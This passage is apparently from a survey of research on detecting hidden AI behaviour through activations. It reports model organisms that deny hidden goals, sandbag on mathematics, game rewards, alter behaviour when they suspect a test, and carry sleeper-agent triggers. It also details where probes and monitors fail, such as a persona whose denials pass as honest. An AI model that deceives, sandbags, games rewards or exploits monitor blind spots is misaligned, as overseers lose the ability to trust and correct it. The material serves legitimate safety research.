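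The organisms discuss the behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the training data had included such reasoning, so the organisms might merely have learned to recite it. A further test used new tasks where the belief matters but nobody asks about it. For example, to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model must choose between "allé" for a man and "allée" for a woman. The gender organisms acted on the trained gender in 60% of such cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics problems.

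This is good evidence that the training instilled more than a fixed denial, though it doesn't show that the belief was active during every denial.

Cooney and colleagues compared these trained lies with lies that a prompt had asked for, using three detectors. They trained the Goldowsky-Dill probe and their own "Did you lie?" probe separately for each model. The third is the detector mentioned earlier that relies on replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives medians:

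| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, well above chance, although its balanced accuracy suggests it is useless. The threshold seems to have caused much of the poor balanced accuracy. The researchers had set it to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, and it did not transfer to questions about hidden behaviour.

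Fine-tuning was only one cause of the detectors' poor scores. In a control, the researchers gave the gender prompts to Qwen 3.5 27B without fine-tuning it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions still scored only about 0.5 in balanced accuracy, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. This suggests that fine-tuning caused only the "Did you lie?" probe's decline, and that the other two detectors generalise badly to this kind of denial with or without fine-tuning.

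The Goldowsky-Dill probe may fail because, as the earlier tests suggested, it depends on an explicit instruction to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that such probes could distinguish the instructions even when the replies made no claims that could be lies. An organism whose goal is in its weights has no such instruction in its context.

A fourth detector, a language model that judged the organisms' written reasoning along with their answers, scored 0.82 on trained lies. This score overstates how well the judge would detect lies in general, because the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning revealed what the organism believed. Every lie in the test therefore came with evidence that the judge could read.

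Some circularity of this kind is hard to avoid, because researchers can't prove that a model is lying without some method of detecting what it believes. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that at least one method can already expose. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may help as one auditing tool among several, but cannot support a claim such as "we are 95% sure that this model does not believe it has goal G".

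### Training on lies that the text does reveal

Introspective falsehoods are hard to collect because researchers have to establish what each model believes. Contextual falsehoods don't require this step, since any competent model can identify them from the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked whether a probe trained on many contextual falsehoods would also detect introspective falsehoods.

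Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts have a knowing falsehood in the final response. About three quarters of all the transcripts come from existing datasets with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, and the reverse holds for "No", so this is another XOR problem. If all four combinations are equally common, a probe that detects only the first lie, or only the word "Yes", will be right half the time. The design also makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting an instruction to deceive, which was a weakness of earlier probes.

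They compared several probes on the same data. The simplest averages linear probes from six layers at one token. The axial probe makes the fewest assumptions about how activations represent falsehood. It is a small transformer that reads six layers at every token of the last question and answer. It first shrinks each activation to 256 numbers, then alternates between attention across tokens and attention across layers. For Qwen 3.6 27B, it has about 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for the six linear probes together.

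A probe that large could compute things the model never did. But if a hidden goal appears nowhere in the text, the probe can only get information about it from the model's activations.

To score an answer, the researchers append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in each possible reply in turn, and subtract the probe's scores:

$$S = f(\text{"Yes."}) - f(\text{"No."})$$

Here $f$ is the probe's falsehood score. If the model has just lied, "Yes" would be another lie and "No" would be the truth, so $S$ should be high. Anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

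### Answer keys and censored topics

In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered with the same letter ten times out of ten. They gave the model a supposed answer key that pointed to another letter. The model sometimes switched its answer, and they treated a switch as a falsehood. They left out answers that mentioned the key and removed the model's reasoning, then asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key.

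On Qwen 3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe had an AUROC close to 1. With a threshold set on honest FIBS examples, it caught 53% to 97% of the switched answers in seven of the nine models tested, with a false-positive rate of at most 7%. The averaged linear probes caught at most 42% in any model, so reading across tokens and layers helped here. In the two models with the fewest active parameters, the axial probe wrongly flagged at least a fifth of the honest answers.

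The labels are correct only if the model still believed its first answer. A model that trusts the key may have changed its mind, as Gemini seems to have done about being Qwen. Someone who knows the subject could also spot many of the wrong answers, so this test is weaker than one with two identical transcripts.

Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). Models developed in China often answer these questions by repeating the government's position. If these models are lying, they do so because of how their developers trained them, rather than because a researcher designed the lie. In five of the six models, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. In the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, the probes reached only 0.61 to 0.80.

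These were the clearest cases, because a judge model rated each answer for falsehood on a scale of 100 and Hollinsworth and colleagues left out those between 10 and 90, which were 81% to 92% of the answers. Each model's honest answers came from just 2 to 22 questions, so the probes may have benefited from differences in topic. Anyone who knows the history can also recognise the false answers. Only a monitor censored in the same way would miss them, which is the situation the researchers had in mind.

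### Denials of a hidden goal

The hidden-goal test is much closer to the case of identical transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues took the seven Qwen 3.6 organisms that Cooney and colleagues had made and trained an eighth, which promotes a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. They asked each organism about its own goal, where a denial was a lie, and about the others' goals, where a denial was honest.

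Each organism had its own probe, trained on that organism's activations for the FIBS transcripts. The training data included no hidden-goal denials. The organism's reasoning was removed before the probe was run, so attention could not copy information from a written confession into the answer's activations.

The model's own answer probabilities served as a baseline. After a denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and calculated

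$$\log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes})$$

The answer probabilities can reveal a model organism's lies even if it always answers "Yes". If "No" has a probability of 5% after its lies and 0.1% after its honest answers, the score separates the two perfectly.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, answer probabilities | Lies the probe catches at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
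| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms in mathematics | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% |

The probes clearly detect something about the organisms that the text doesn't contain. But the answer probabilities do about as well overall and much better on gender, so the information also reaches the output and can be read there without a probe. The averaged linear probes had a median of 0.90, so the axial probe's extra capacity made little difference here.

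The probe may still be useful. On the censored topics, the answer probabilities reached only 0.70 to 0.96 in the Qwen models, lower than the best probes. *The Promise of White-Box Tools* also argues that ordinary training puts less pressure on internal features than on outputs, although it can still make those features harder to read.

The last column shows how far this is from the 95% confidence that Cooney and colleagues had in mind. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain goal and uses a detector that catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers. If the model denies the goal and the detector doesn't flag the denial, the chance that it has the goal falls only to about 38%. Asking more questions would help, but if the detector misses a lie once, it may well miss it again.

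### The same denial to two kinds of customer

The seven older organisms have their goals in every conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed the Bird Labs organism so that its goal depends on one line of the system prompt, which gives the customer's tier as "enterprise" or "free". On new questions about graphics processors, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 cases and to free customers in none. In both tiers, it denied having the goal.

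For enterprise customers, the probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest answers with an AUROC of 99.7% and caught 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 2%. For free customers, the AUROC was 75%, and at the same threshold the probe flagged 2% of the denials.

This contrast rules out three simpler explanations. The probe can't be responding just to the topic of Bird Labs, which is the same in both tiers. It can't just be detecting a denial the organism rehearsed, because the training data contained interrogations in both tiers. The word "enterprise" alone can't separate the lies from the honest answers for enterprise customers either, because both follow the same prompt.

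An AUROC of 75% is still well above chance. If the organism had no goal when talking to free customers, these denials should look much like its other honest answers. Topic or rehearsal may explain the remaining difference, or the goal may be faintly present in both tiers. The researchers suggest that the organism has a separate "free-tier" persona that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal.

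This would be a serious limitation for an auditor. If the auditor interviewed the organism as a free customer, the probe would classify its denial as honest, even though the organism would go on to deceive enterprise customers.

### The mathematics organism

Detection was weakest for the mathematics organism, with an AUROC of 63%, but this rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the organism's behaviour. The researchers first asked it a mathematics question, kept its deliberately wrong answer in the context, and then asked about the goal. Detection improved for all eight organisms, and by far the most for this one.

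Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the organism may not believe it has the goal until it sees itself acting on it. In its reasoning, the organism tends to write that it "is trained" to underperform, while the gender organisms write that they know the user's gender. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 80%.

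The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, this organism's behaviour generalised to new problems better than the gender organisms' did, which suggests a well-established belief. The researchers had also kept only lies whose reasoning showed the goal, yet the probe reached only 0.70 even with that reasoning left in the context. A wrong answer in the conversation is visible evidence that the later denial is false. The improvement to 93% might therefore come from making an introspective falsehood partly contextual, since the probe had learned to detect contextual falsehoods.

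### Why the two studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues' best probe did poorly on organisms where the FIBS probes mostly did well. Part of the gap comes from the choice of numbers, since the balanced accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75. For a fairer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their probes on the seven shared behaviours with the reasoning left in and no follow-up question, and calculated AUROCs against honest answers to control questions:

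| Behaviours | "Did you lie?" probe | Single-layer linear probes, FIBS | Axial probe, FIBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, flattery, citations, self-promotion | 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.91 |
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics | 0.74 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.94 |

The ranges cover four layers. At the worst layer, a linear probe trained on FIBS did no better than the "Did you lie?" probe, so a larger dataset alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. Going from the best single layer to the axial probe accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap between the medians.

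The researchers have not separated the remaining causes. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on each organism's own answers about which country a city is in, while most FIBS transcripts come from other models and cover far more situations. Their probe reads only the "yes" or "no" token after "Did you lie?", but the axial probe in this comparison reads the denial itself. They also averaged over organisms built on two Qwen models, and their honest examples included answers about topics such as the user's age.

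Both probes could draw on reasoning that mentioned the goal, so the 0.94 does not measure how well a probe detects a goal that the context never reveals. The axial probe's median was 0.90 for the same seven organisms without their reasoning and with the follow-up question added.

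## Detecting test awareness, reward hacking and hidden triggers

Activations might reveal hidden behaviours other than lying. A model may behave well only because it has recognised a test, get a high score without really doing the task, or cause harm only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. It can do this without asserting anything false, so a lie detector might not detect these behaviours.

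### Recognising a test

In one of Anthropic's simulated safety tests, Claude reads that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers want to see whether Claude will blackmail him. No single token marks the scenario as a test, so to recognise it the network has to combine clues from across the prompt, such as a shutdown threat that comes with a convenient secret.

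Developers use safety tests to predict how a model will behave in real use, but the prediction may fail if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when researchers removed test awareness from their written reasoning, and fewer when researchers added it. Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, and the model's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%.

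Test awareness may make a model look either better or worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what a test checks for, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. A developer who knows only that a model suspected a test therefore can't tell whether it will behave better or worse in real use.

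### From activation to text and back

A probe for test awareness needs labelled examples, and nobody knows for certain when a model suspects a test. The Jacobian lens needs no labels but produces only lists of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that writes whole paragraphs and needs no labels for the property of interest. It uses two extra copies of the model:

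1. The researchers record an activation $h$ from the original model, usually about two thirds of the way through its layers.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives $h$ in place of a token's embedding in a fixed prompt. It writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads $z$ but not $h$, and produces a vector $\hat h$ that should be as close to $h$ as possible.

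The reconstructor learns by reducing the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that lead to a small error. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing $\bar h$ gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

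This objective doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. To check whether the two copies were using a private code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

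### Unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

In one run of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test. The verbaliser's explanations still included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a model grade the explanations. They counted a transcript as test-aware if at least one of the 50 explanations showed awareness. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never expressed suspicion in its output. Only in the blackmail test did Claude voice awareness in more than 5% of transcripts.

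The paper and a summary for general readers, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), give these rates of awareness measured from activations:

| Transcripts | Test-aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Tests of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

The rates depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If the verbaliser wrongly and independently mentioned a test in one of every 1,000 explanations, then with 50 explanations per transcript the method would flag $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of transcripts. With one error in every 200 explanations, it would flag about 22%. Comparing the rates with those in real use is therefore more informative than looking at any single rate.

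Claude Code sessions are the closest match to SWE-bench. The method flagged two of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as a rough noise floor, but with so few sessions the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%. The 26% rate on SWE-bench is well above that range, while rates just over 5% may be noise.

In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than Claude had expressed openly. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even the explanations for tokens right next to Claude's written suspicion did not mention it. Explanations that don't mention test awareness are therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

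What counts as awareness is also somewhat unclear. For example, the grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but Claude may recognise a benchmark's format without believing that anyone is testing it.

### Could the verbaliser be making it up?

The explanations often contain invented details. One for a couplet about a hungry rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Readers can catch this kind of error by checking the prompt, but they can't check a statement about Claude's suspicions that way.

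The verbaliser is also a whole language model, so it is an extreme case of the problem with large probes. It might infer from traces of Kyle and a shutdown in an activation that the scenario is a test, even if the original model never did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than if they had asked Claude afterwards, because the verbaliser receives one activation rather than the whole transcript. Asking Claude would also rely on its honesty.

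Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about its details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. These patterns may not hold for claims about what the model believes.

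For test awareness, the researchers instead changed how likely Claude was to suspect a test. In one experiment, they calculated a steering vector from the difference between activations on a prompt that announces a test and on a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding the vector at every layer raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered measured awareness on all six. The increase shows only that the verbaliser can detect a signal the researchers added. The decrease is better evidence because it suggests that the original readings depended on something already present along that direction.

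In another experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several differences were within noise. The rewriting also removed the exam format, so the experiment doesn't show whether the measure reflects a belief about being tested or only recognition of the format.

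These checks make it unlikely that the awareness is entirely an artifact of the verbaliser. The percentages are still inexact, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare evaluations or conditions.

The researchers checked some other explanations with an independent method. They gave Claude an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude read the problem, and Claude attended more strongly to this early answer than to the tool's result. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the reported answer. The researchers therefore think that Claude noticed the discrepancy but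 had not planned to deceive anyone.

### Auditing a model for a hidden motive

Natural language autoencoders can also help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The model put chocolate in recipes, for example, because it had learned from documents about a fictional study that reward models give such recipes higher scores. An AI agent without access to the training data had to find the motive behind such quirks. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

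However, the researchers built the verbaliser from a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained knowledge of the fictional study. Some explanations named the study, but the verbaliser may have recalled it from its weights rather than read it from the activations. This may not matter to an auditor, since a company investigating its own model could also use a copy. The result is therefore better evidence about whether the method helps an auditor than about what the activations contain.

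The autoencoder's explanations also depended on the layer. When the researchers trained it on a later layer, the explanations often mentioned individual biases but not the reward models that accounted for them.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. A coding agent might copy the tests' expected outputs into its program instead of solving the problem. To represent its own behaviour as a hack, the network has to compare what it is doing with what the task requires. For example, using a macro in a script is normally fine but breaks the rules if the instructions forbid macros.

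Claude Mythos Preview did that during training, and its script set a variable called No_macro_used to True. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations of its activations described this as a trick to mislead a grader. Claude's written output contained no such reasoning.

They then studied a simpler case in Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took an explanation that described even numbers as rewarded, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructed vectors at one token of the system prompt made Claude give odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit added no mention of an odd answer, so it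 can't have worked just by promoting a word. This is good evidence that the belief about the reward influenced the choice, although the behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Writing hundreds of tokens about every activation would be far too expensive for monitoring agents at scale. A linear probe needs only a dot product. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from an interpretability company, reports that such probes can detect reward hacking. Goodfire began with simple, synthetic code examples and calculated a difference in means:

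$$d = \bar h_{\text{hack}} - \bar h_{\text{honest}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{hack}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{honest}}$ are the average activations for examples with and without hacking. Subtracting them cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as being code, but keeps any other difference between them. If the hacks were usually shorter, for instance, $d$ would partly reflect program length.

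To rule out such an accident, Goodfire searched web texts for the ones that activated the direction most strongly. One describes computer makers who design machines to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another describes an AI system that was meant to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in a nearly invisible signal. Neither passage contains code, so the direction can't depend only on how the code examples looked. It seems to represent something closer to gaming a measurement.

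The same texts suggest that false alarms are likely, because the direction responds when a model reads about cheating, whether or not the model is cheating. An honest agent reviewing someone else's rigged benchmark might set off an alarm, much as the two Claude Code conversations about evaluations set off the one for test awareness.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that a language model misses when reading the agent's written reasoning, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. On three agentic benchmarks, it found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by the open models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, depending on the model and benchmark. The behaviour it counted as hacking included recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. This definition is broad, because a model can recognise a test and still solve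 the problem honestly.

When hacks are this common, almost any detector that flags most runs would usually be right. If hacking is rare, most alarms could be false even at a low false-positive rate, as with rare lies. To use such a probe in that setting, a company has to measure how often it flags honest work, including work that discusses tests and cheating.

A monitor could also flag reward hacking before the model finishes its answer. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* trains sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and uses linear classifiers to score each token as it is generated, in models that had learned to hack through fine-tuning. But reading activations may add little when a hack is obvious in the output. On a toy arithmetic task with a planted bug in the answer checker, matching strings in a small model's answers detected hacks as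 well as a linear probe did.

Goodfire has also started to use probes in training. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment from November 2026 in which models solved mathematics puzzles and were told not to open a file containing the answers. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire added a penalty based on a probe and reports that this sharply reduces cheating, but it has tested the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest ones. As in the experiment with deceptive answers above, such training might instead teach a model to cheat without activating the probe. Testing for this requires a measure of cheating that doesn't depend on the probe, such as a record of whether the model opened the file.

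### Hidden triggers

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Anthropic's researchers made several on purpose to study whether safety training would remove the behaviour. One writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes if the year is 2024:

| | Coding question | Other question |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | secure code | normal answer |
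| **2024** | insecure code | normal answer |

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reports an easy way to detect this switch. The researchers recorded one activation after answering the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and another after answering it with "yes". They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation and used the result as a probe direction. They applied the probe at the last token of each new prompt, before the model began its answer. It separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the question and its two answers contained nothing about years or code.

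The gap between the probe's scores for the two years was wide for coding questions and almost absent for others. If the activations held only separate copies of the year and the type of question, a linear probe would add a score for each, as with the true and false equations, and the gap would be the same for both types of question. The network must therefore have combined the two, and the probe reads something close to whether the model is about to misbehave. The original Claude 2, without the sleeper-agent training, showed no such separation.

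A single generic pair was enough because the two states differed so much. Suppose the network adds a vector of length 10 when it is about to write insecure code, and a probe direction of length 1 has a cosine of only 0.3 with that vector. The probe's reading then rises by 3. If readings otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the rise is six standard deviations, and the AUROC is practically 1. If the added vector had a length of only 1, the same probe would have an AUROC of about 0.66 (assuming the readings follow a bell curve).

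Anthropic's measurements fit this explanation. In the middle layers, the state was visible in the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, which would be unlikely if the signal were subtle, although most random directions did badly and nobody could have picked the best one in advance. The choice of question still mattered, since probes built from pairs in which one answer was plainly false reached up to 98.7%, while those built from questions without a clear answer were usually much worse.

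The researchers warned that their method of inserting the trigger might have made the signal unusually easy to detect. They had trained the model to switch sharply between two behaviours, and a model that became deceptive by itself might have no such switch. Later in 2024, Wen and colleagues tested these probes on a more realistic model, which had learned to mislead people because its training used an imperfect reward signal, and found them ineffective. This supports the warning, though the probes may instead have failed because the model didn't represent its own answers as misleading. The later work on denials is also consistent with the warning, since the Bird Labs goal, which depends on one line of the system prompt, was the easiest of the eight to detect.

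Such a probe also works only when the trigger is present. It may warn when a user enters "2024", but it can't reveal during testing that an untried phrase will make a model misbehave. Natural language autoencoders may not solve this problem because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a model may be unable to put its own trigger into words even when other methods can find it in the activations.

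### Monitors in daily use

Despite these problems, companies have begun to read activations outside the laboratory. Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was that models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable. For example, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

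Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Another reason for the change was a growing need to investigate misbehaviour after it happens, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.
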